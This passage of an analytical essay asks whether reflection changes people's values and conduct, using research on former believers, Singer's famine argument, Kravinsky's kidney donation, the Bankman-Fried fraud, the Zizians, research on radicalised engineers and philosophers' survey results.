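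Young criticizes the design because everyone answered questions about their religious identity first, which may have reminded believers and former believers of what their religion expects. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely to matter, because the participants answered so many other questions. Even if Young is right, the reminder could affect former believers only if some of the old expectations still influenced them.

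The third study used the New Zealand panel, with the same number of people as the personality study, so the two are not independent. Religious people were about twice as likely as others to volunteer. In any given year, people were also much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose it and stop. This is weaker evidence of residue than it seems, because most volunteers probably continue from one year to the next whatever happens to their beliefs. It would be more useful to know whether volunteers who left their religion stopped volunteering more often than those who kept it.

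*Religious Pro-Sociality?* reports an experiment in which 766 Spaniards played games that involved dividing money with strangers. The 30 per cent who had no religion gave away less than the others. Among these people, the experiment found no detectable residue of a religious upbringing in how they played. The researchers took this as evidence against the theory that parents pass on such values to their children, and suspected that recent events in people's lives matter more. But only about 230 participants had no religion, and since most Spanish adults grew up Catholic, few of the 230 can have had a secular upbringing to compare with.

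Generosity is also only one part of morality. *The amoral atheist?* notes that religious people behave better than nonreligious people in some ways, and the same or worse in other ways. Someone who gives a little less to charity after leaving her church might also become less prejudiced.

### How long residue lasts

Sam Hardy, who worked on the American study with Schwadel, told Deseret News that people who leave "basically become gradually more like nones", meaning people with no religion. The newspaper was covering a report from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, which found that people who leave become less committed to loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Their concern for others also weakens slowly, although they still give to charity at high rates. The university and the newspaper both belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which has an interest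 in what people believe about leaving. Other research points the same way. Chen and Streib wrote in their preprint that signs of residue seemed to give way to a growing indifference to religion, though they left this out of the published abstract.

Political opinions seem to change sooner. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples totaling 11,017 people from three countries. Former believers were more liberal than religious people, and the samples that followed people over time were meant to test whether they became more liberal after leaving. People often learn their politics from their congregation and can just as easily learn new politics from new friends, so any change may come more from the people around them than from reflection.

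### Habit, company or a faith that never quite went

Residue suggests that values learned from examples don't depend heavily on the theory people offer for them. If they did, refuting the theory should weaken the values. A man who learned to visit the sick by going along with his mother may have been told that God wanted him to, but he also learned where the hospital was, what to say and how it felt to be useful. He still knows these things after he stops believing in God. Residue is therefore evidence against the simplest form of destabilization, and it fits the view that reflection leaves conduct mostly as it was.

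Another possible explanation is that the values were never especially religious. Almost everyone in America learns to keep promises and help neighbours from school and television as well as from church, so former believers could be expected to keep doing both. But this shared culture can't easily explain why former believers differ from people in the same country who never had a religion, as they did in all three places that Van Tongeren's group first studied.

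The company people keep may sustain their values after they lose their faith. In an article for The Conversation, Schwadel and Hardy describe several ways in which religion shapes values, including habits of thought, practices such as prayer, and social ties. Social ties often survive a loss of faith. A woman who no longer believes may still have lunch with her parents every Sunday and live among the friends she made at church. If her values last because these people expect them of her, her case doesn't show that habit alone would preserve them. Plato's young man, who stops caring about his family, might still fare as badly as Plato feared. The influence of social ties would also help explain why religious residue fades, since people see less of their old congregation every year.

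Many people who leave a religion keep part of it. In the Bielefeld study, a quarter of the American leavers went on practising their religion in private, and surveys that ask only what religion someone belongs to would count them as having none. Other leavers may barely have changed. According to the figures in *Faith after an Earthquake*, 248 of the 1,708 New Zealanders in the panel who had a religion in 2009 had none by 2011. It is hard to believe that one in seven went through anything like Jouffroy's December night in two years, and some probably gave a different answer without changing what they believed. Others return to religion, and Deseret News cites estimates that put their share of American leavers at between 17 and 29 per cent.

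Such people could make residue appear where there is none. Suppose a quarter of the people a survey records as leavers have not really left and are just like believers, while the rest are just like people who were never religious. The average leaver would then score a quarter of the way from the never religious to the believers. Former believers would seem to occupy what Van Tongeren, as the John Templeton Foundation quotes him, calls a "psychological middle ground", even though no individual was in the middle. This probably can't account for the young Americans, whose views on tradition and conformity were much closer to those of believers than the average in this example.

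Finally, the people who leave may not have been relying on their religion for their values. Chen and Streib's leavers had doubted its teachings years earlier, so their values probably depended on something else by then. If their values had changed along with their beliefs, a study that starts shortly before they leave would also miss most of the change. Plato worried about people who firmly believe what they were taught and then hear it refuted, and the panels contain few of them. Jouffroy may have been one, at least when he was young. He went on to teach philosophy at the Collège de France and sit in parliament, but a single case is weak evidence.

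## Demanding and extreme conclusions since 1972

Jouffroy lost beliefs he had grown up with through reflection. People can also keep an ordinary belief and realize, on reflection, that it requires far more than they had supposed. The best-known modern example is an argument about famine by Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who later worked on the meat and charity experiments.

### Singer's pond

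*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) begins with East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into destitute refugees by November 1971, when Singer was writing. His first premise is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His second is that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving up things that matter much less, such as new clothes they don't need for warmth. Singer concludes that they ought to give the money away, and that it is wrong not to.

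The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Singer illustrates with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death. Hardly anyone disagrees. Singer then argues that the differences people usually cite between the pond and a famine don't matter. A child ten yards away is easier to notice than one in Bengal, but relief organizations can help both, and no impartial principle would give a child less weight because of where she is. Other people could also help the refugees, but a passer-by would still have to save the drowning child if several others stood by and did nothing.

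Singer argues that a person may have to give more than £5 even if £5 from everyone would be enough, because not everyone is going to give £5. On his figures, keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost £464 million, or about £52 each, so £5 would support one of them for about five weeks. Donations from all sources had reached £65 million.

How much a person must give depends on the version of the principle. Under the strong version, she must give until giving more would cause her and her dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. That would leave her not much better off than a refugee. Singer thought this version was correct, but he also offered a moderate one, which requires people to prevent very bad things only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought that if people followed even the moderate version, the consumer society would slow and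 might end.

Singer's conclusion is so far from what most people believe that a reader could reasonably reject his principle rather than accept the conclusion. Singer replies that people's ordinary judgments have no bearing on whether he is right. But his pond example persuades readers because they trust their ordinary judgment that it would be wrong to walk past a drowning child. He needs a reason to trust this judgment more than the equally ordinary one that people may buy a new coat while strangers starve. His reason is impartiality, which he thinks is part of what makes a judgment a moral one.

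The philosopher John Arthur disagreed, arguing that people may give extra weight to their own interests simply because those interests are theirs. In a later postscript, Singer rejected this but conceded another of Arthur's points, that a person could think dressing fashionably is morally significant without being obviously irrational. The moderate principle would then require very little of her, so Singer decided that it was too weak. But the moderate principle was the one that had seemed undeniable. Readers must accept much more at the start to grant the strong principle, which he still defended.

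Saving one child also differs from saving one child after another. Each £5 gift is a trivial sacrifice, but a thousand of them together are not, so what the moderate principle requires depends on whether a person considers each gift separately or adds up everything she has given. Ordinary convictions lead to the most demanding conclusion only if she considers each gift separately, and the philosopher Garrett Cullity has argued that she should add them up.

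Singer also considered an older worry, raised by Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that if a moral code demands much more than ordinary people can manage, they may stop obeying any of it. He thought this risk was remote and that people can do more when those around them expect more. So far there is little evidence either way, apart from the Riverside study, in which students who read Singer on charity came to view luxuries slightly more favorably, if anything.

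### Zell Kravinsky's arithmetic

Singer ended his essay by saying that philosophers who accept the conclusion should act on it, or at least make a start. Zell Kravinsky, a property investor near Philadelphia with doctorates in composition theory and on Milton, went much further than most philosophers have. Parker (2004) describes in *The Gift* how he built a fortune of nearly $45 million while wearing a $20 thrift-store suit. In 2002 and 2003, he and his wife, Emily, gave away almost all of the money, including about $30 million for a school of public health at Ohio State University.

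He kept a mortgaged house, two minivans and about $80,000, and set up trust funds for his wife, his children and his sister's children. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), he also knew he could always make more money, though he planned to give that away too.

Then he read about people who donate kidneys to strangers. He put his risk of dying in the operation at 1 in 4,000 and believed that the recipient would certainly die without it. He reasoned that refusing would mean valuing his life at 4,000 times hers. He was probably too pessimistic about her chances. Donnell Reid, who received the kidney in July 2003, had been on dialysis for eight years and was studying for a degree in social work. But even if she had only a one in ten chance of dying without his kidney, by the same reasoning refusing would still mean valuing his life at 400 times hers.

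Kravinsky also put the chance that one of his four children would someday need a kidney only he could give at 1 in 250,000 at most. He remembered his wife telling him that however small the risk, they were his family and the recipient didn't count, but she told Parker that she had objected because his digestive problems made him unsuited to surgery. He left the house at six in the morning without telling her, and she read about the operation in a newspaper.

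Before the operation, Kravinsky had told a friend that anyone who keeps both kidneys is taking a life. Singer's essay does not go this far. One can think it is wrong to leave a child in the pond without thinking it is the same as pushing her in. Singer told Parker that we should admire people like Kravinsky but not blame those who do less. This is consistent with the essay's claim that not giving is wrong, because a utilitarian can think an act is wrong and also think that blaming people for it would do no good.

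Kravinsky then found it hard to stop giving. "The reasons for giving a lot are the reasons for giving more," he said. He thought about giving away his other kidney and living on dialysis, and then about giving all his organs, which could save at least three or four people. He believed he ought to do this but said he didn't have the nerve and couldn't do it to his family. By 2004 he had gone back to investing in property and planned to give his share to charity.

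Almost everybody would agree that Zell Kravinsky should not kill himself so that others could have his organs. Kravinsky treated that judgment as a failure of courage rather than as a reason to doubt his theory. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a similar objection about his children, telling Ian Parker, who profiled Kravinsky in The New Yorker, that a father who is no more concerned about his own children than about anyone else's is a defective parent, whether or not his attitude produces the most good. William Godwin had come to a similar view two centuries earlier, after publishing his thought experiment about a fire in the archbishop's palace.

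Factors other than argument also influenced Kravinsky. His father was a socialist who railed against the rich, and a childhood friend thought Kravinsky was desperate to do something so good that his parents could not deny it. He had been severely depressed after his elder sister died, and when he first talked of giving everything away, his friends spent hours telling him that he was depressed again. He agreed, but said he was depressed because he hadn't done enough. He also said that each gift made him more certain that he should give more, so his conduct was also changing his convictions.

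Depression and a need for praise could explain why he wanted to make some great sacrifice, but not why he chose to give a stranger a working kidney at a 1 in 4,000 risk to himself. He probably chose it because he had weighed that risk against the benefit to the stranger.

Few people have done the same. Deseret News' *Philanthropist donates kidney to a stranger* reports that strangers had received 133 of the 46,261 kidneys taken from living donors in the United States since 1988, or about 1 in 350. This understates how many people were willing. Parker found that American hospitals began accepting offers to donate to strangers only in the late 1990s, though the surgeon Joseph Murray had received three by 1954, from a prisoner, a homeless man and a nun.

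### Ten per cent

Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord founded in 2009, asks for much less. Its members pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities until they retire. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits Singer's essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement.

About 10,000 people had taken the pledge by 2025. University teachers have assigned Singer's essay for fifty years. If a million students have read it, which seems a cautious guess, the number of pledgers would equal 1 per cent of the number of student readers. Even that figure would overstate the essay's effect, because some pledgers never read it and others were already generous.

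It is harder to say how many members keep the pledge. It is not legally binding, and recording donations is optional, so a member with no recent donations on record may have stopped giving or only stopped recording. If 5 per cent of members stopped giving each year, only about 36 per cent would still be giving after twenty years.

A fixed percentage solves Kravinsky's problem of where to stop, though Singer's premises don't imply ten percent in particular. It also gives members a label, as "vegetarian" does, and the company of others who give. A person who gives away a tenth of her salary may find it fairly ordinary if her friends do the same.

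### Sam Bankman-Fried

The philosopher William MacAskill, an early leader of Giving What We Can, also promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate the money. He suggested it to Sam Bankman-Fried, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who already cared about animal welfare. Bankman-Fried became a trader and then founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

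A year later a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. FTX had let Alameda Research, a trading firm he owned, take the exchange's customers' money. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, and that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand. An appeals court heard Bankman-Fried's appeal in November 2025. The jury had to decide whether he had intentionally committed the crimes, but not whether philosophy had led him to do so.

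He had certainly stated extreme views. In an interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would accept a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and whether he would keep playing. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would. Each bet increases the expected value of the world by 2 per cent, so after ten bets the expected value would be

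(0.51 × 2)^10 ≈ 1.22

times what it was at the start. But the chance that any world would be left is

0.51^10 ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 840. A person who cares only about expected value should keep playing, and will almost certainly destroy everything. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the theory.

Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried considered himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that framework. If this is accurate, he resembles Lukács, who had also decided in advance that ordinary prohibitions could give way to a higher aim. But Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a shorter sentence, and even if he did express these views, he may not have acted on them.

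Bankman-Fried gave conflicting accounts, either of which could be self-serving. Soon after the collapse, in messages she published in Vox, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front. He replied that a lot of it was, though not all. He later said he had meant the way companies present themselves, not his own commitment to doing good.

MacAskill argued at the time that if Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, he had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, the movement that grew up around these ideas, because its leading writers had warned against doing harm for the greater good. A utilitarian could also condemn the fraud because it put other people's savings at risk and damaged the causes he wanted to fund. This shows that utilitarianism did not require the fraud, but the theory may still have played a part. Someone who thinks stealing is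 wrong only when it does more harm than good has to estimate the harm, and Bankman-Fried was estimating it while his own company was in trouble. A flat rule against taking customers' money, if he had followed it, would have stopped him regardless of his estimate.

Many people also commit financial fraud without any moral theory. Bernard Madoff stole more, and people don't generally attribute his fraud to utilitarianism. Thousands of people have given away money for reasons like Bankman-Fried's, and hardly any of them are known to have stolen it. These comparisons count against the idea that the arguments usually lead to crime. They are weaker evidence about Bankman-Fried himself, because few of those people controlled billions of dollars belonging to others.

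### The Zizians

The people outsiders call the Zizians took their ideas partly from the rationalist movement, a loose network centred on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members try to reason better and often worry about artificial intelligence. The name comes from the blogger Jack LaSota, who writes as Ziz. The Associated Press and Wired have reported that their beliefs included strict veganism, an unusual approach to decision theory and the idea that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values.

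The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officials had linked the group to six deaths. One of the dead was Curtis Lind, who had rented land in Vallejo, California, to several of its members and was stabbed there in January 2025. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murdering him. Three days after Lind's death, a shootout in Vermont killed the border patrol agent David Maland and a German citizen travelling with Teresa Youngblut. Federal prosecutors charged Youngblut with Maland's murder and announced in August 2025 that they would seek the death penalty. Youngblut pleaded not guilty.

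The other deaths were in 2022. Lind shot and killed one of his tenants during an attack in which prosecutors allege two others tried to kill him. A couple whose daughter was associated with the group were found shot dead in their home in Pennsylvania. The daughter has denied killing them. LaSota faced weapons and trespassing charges in Maryland but no murder charge. By the autumn of 2025, no court had convicted anyone over any of the six deaths.

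Until courts establish who did what, and why, nobody can say that the group's philosophy caused the killings. Even if the charges are true, the motives may be simpler. Lind was due to testify against the people accused of attacking him, and prosecutors allege that Snyder killed him to prevent it. Many people with no interest in decision theory have killed witnesses for the same reason.

The group is also tiny. Reporters have named perhaps a dozen associates, while many thousands of people have read the same websites. The associates differed from other readers partly in how they lived. Several had cut themselves off from their families and lived in trucks and other cramped quarters with people who shared their beliefs.

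### Goetz's hypothesis

In *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, the programmer Phil Goetz (2009) proposed an explanation of why thoughtful people sometimes act on ideas that their neighbours hold but don't act on. He started from religion, where he had noticed that adult converts are often more zealous than people who grew up in the same faith. In his account, people raised in a faith also learn, without being told, which parts they can ignore, while converts have only the text. As a child, Goetz heard missionaries laugh about new converts who tried to follow Old Testament commandments or expected God to cure their diseases, and he remembered thinking that these people had merely believed what they read.

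Goetz compared this unspoken knowledge to an immune system. Every culture contains beliefs that would be dangerous if people acted on them consistently, along with habits and blind spots that prevent them from doing so. Americans, for example, long professed that all people are equal while keeping slaves. A person who learns to reason systematically may notice the blind spots and get rid of them but keep the belief, and then accept whatever it implies. Goetz offered no sure way to tell when this has happened, but he suggested treating a conclusion that feels repulsive as a warning.

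Singer's argument fits this description well. Most people already say that a distant child's life matters as much as a nearby one's, but they have learned not to act as if it did. The reasoner in Goetz's hypothesis keeps a conviction and loses whatever used to limit it, unlike the young man in Plato's warning, who loses his convictions and follows his appetites.

A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation for the zeal of converts. People don't choose the religion they are born into, but converting as an adult takes motivation, so adult converts are likely to be zealous already. Goetz had no evidence that ruled out this selection effect. People who convert in order to marry could provide a test, because they weren't raised in the religion but have no special zeal. If they also take the rules more literally than their in-laws do, Goetz is probably right.

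Goetz may also be wrong that the protection is illogical. Orthodox Jews follow many of the commandments that seem unmanageable to a newcomer, and they rely on centuries of careful argument about what each one requires. Christians have an explicit doctrine about why much of the old law no longer binds them. A convert who has read only the scripture lacks these arguments as well as the habits, and might become less extreme with more study.

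Other people can also provide the protection. Kravinsky's friends argued with him for hours and delayed his first gifts. Later the hospital put off his operation to make sure he was serious, and a lawyer talked him out of arranging an illegal kidney sale. He accepted conclusions as extreme as anything Bankman-Fried said to Cowen, but he harmed nobody except perhaps his family. Bankman-Fried lived and worked with a small circle of colleagues, many of whom shared his outlook and depended on him for their jobs. If the reporting on the Zizians is right, they had even fewer people around them who would disagree.

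The three cases make isolation and group pressure look more dangerous than the arguments themselves, but they can't establish this because they were chosen for being extraordinary. The causes are also hard to separate. Accepting a strange conclusion tends to drive away friends who don't share it, and people who are already lonely or unwell may be more attracted to a group that claims to answer every question.

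### Engineers and extremists

To support his hypothesis, Goetz wrote that over half of 75 Muslim terrorists studied by Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey had gone to a Western college, while only 9 per cent had attended religious schools. He suggested that the terrorists had learned in the West to take their beliefs to logical conclusions. But Bergen and Pandey's figure for college attendance seems to have covered colleges of any kind. The people they studied had also been involved in attacks on Westerners, and a group planning such an attack abroad has good reason to choose people who speak foreign languages and can get visas.

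Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog made a more careful count in *Why Are There So Many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009). They collected information on 404 members of violent Islamist groups and learned what 178 of them had studied at university. Seventy-eight, or 44 per cent, had studied engineering, a far higher share than among students in their countries. Islamic studies came second, with 34 members.

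This is weak support for Goetz, because Gambetta and Hertog also found that engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups. Engineers learn to apply rules consistently, but if such systematic thinking made people act on whatever creed they met, it should have drawn engineers to the violent left too, since Marxism is at least as systematic as Islamism. Gambetta and Hertog concluded that some engineers have a mindset that suits Islamism in particular, and that many in the Muslim world had also trained for careers that their countries' weak economies could not provide.

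Temperament and disappointment may therefore explain more than reasoning does. The numbers are also very weak evidence about any individual engineer, because 78 is a tiny fraction of the engineers in Muslim countries. Researchers can count only members whose education is on record, and those members are more likely to have been leaders.

### The same philosophers eleven years later

If reflection often overturned people's values, we would expect philosophers' ethical views to change a good deal over the years. The PhilPapers surveys asked professional philosophers for their views in 2009 and 2020, and a few hundred people took part both times. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards some positions in ethics. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. Moral realists think there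 are moral facts.

| Answer | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Deontology | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Moral realism | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Divert the trolley to kill one and save five | 74.8 | 67.4 |
| Don't divert it | 6.2 | 10.7 |

None of these figures changed by more than eight points. Some of the change comes from the questionnaire, because in 2020 it was easier to accept several answers, and people who did so weren't counted towards any single answer. To allow for this, PhilPeople, the website that publishes the comparison, calculates a "swing", which measures how an answer's share changed relative to the average share of all the answers to the same question. Consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, still had a swing of 4 points against it.

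The trolley question had the largest swing, almost 6 points away from diverting the trolley. Thomson, who had done more than anyone to make the problem famous, may have contributed to this. She had long held that a bystander may divert the trolley, but she argued in a 2008 article that he may not.

These small changes are weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because they are net changes. The share of consequentialists would have fallen from 29.4 to 23.7 per cent whether about one in five had given up the view and nobody had adopted it, or half had given it up and converts from other theories had replaced most of them. Only a count of how many individuals changed their answers could distinguish these cases.

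The people who answered twice were also professionals by 2009, and most had probably settled their main views as students. Larger changes may happen earlier, or between generations. In 2020 the survey included a question about eating animals for the first time, and 45 per cent of philosophers thought that eating meat was ordinarily wrong, including 18 per cent who objected to all animal products. Younger philosophers were more likely to hold this stricter view (the correlation between veganism and year of birth was 0.27). They may have met the arguments at a more impressionable age, or grown up with more vegetarian friends.
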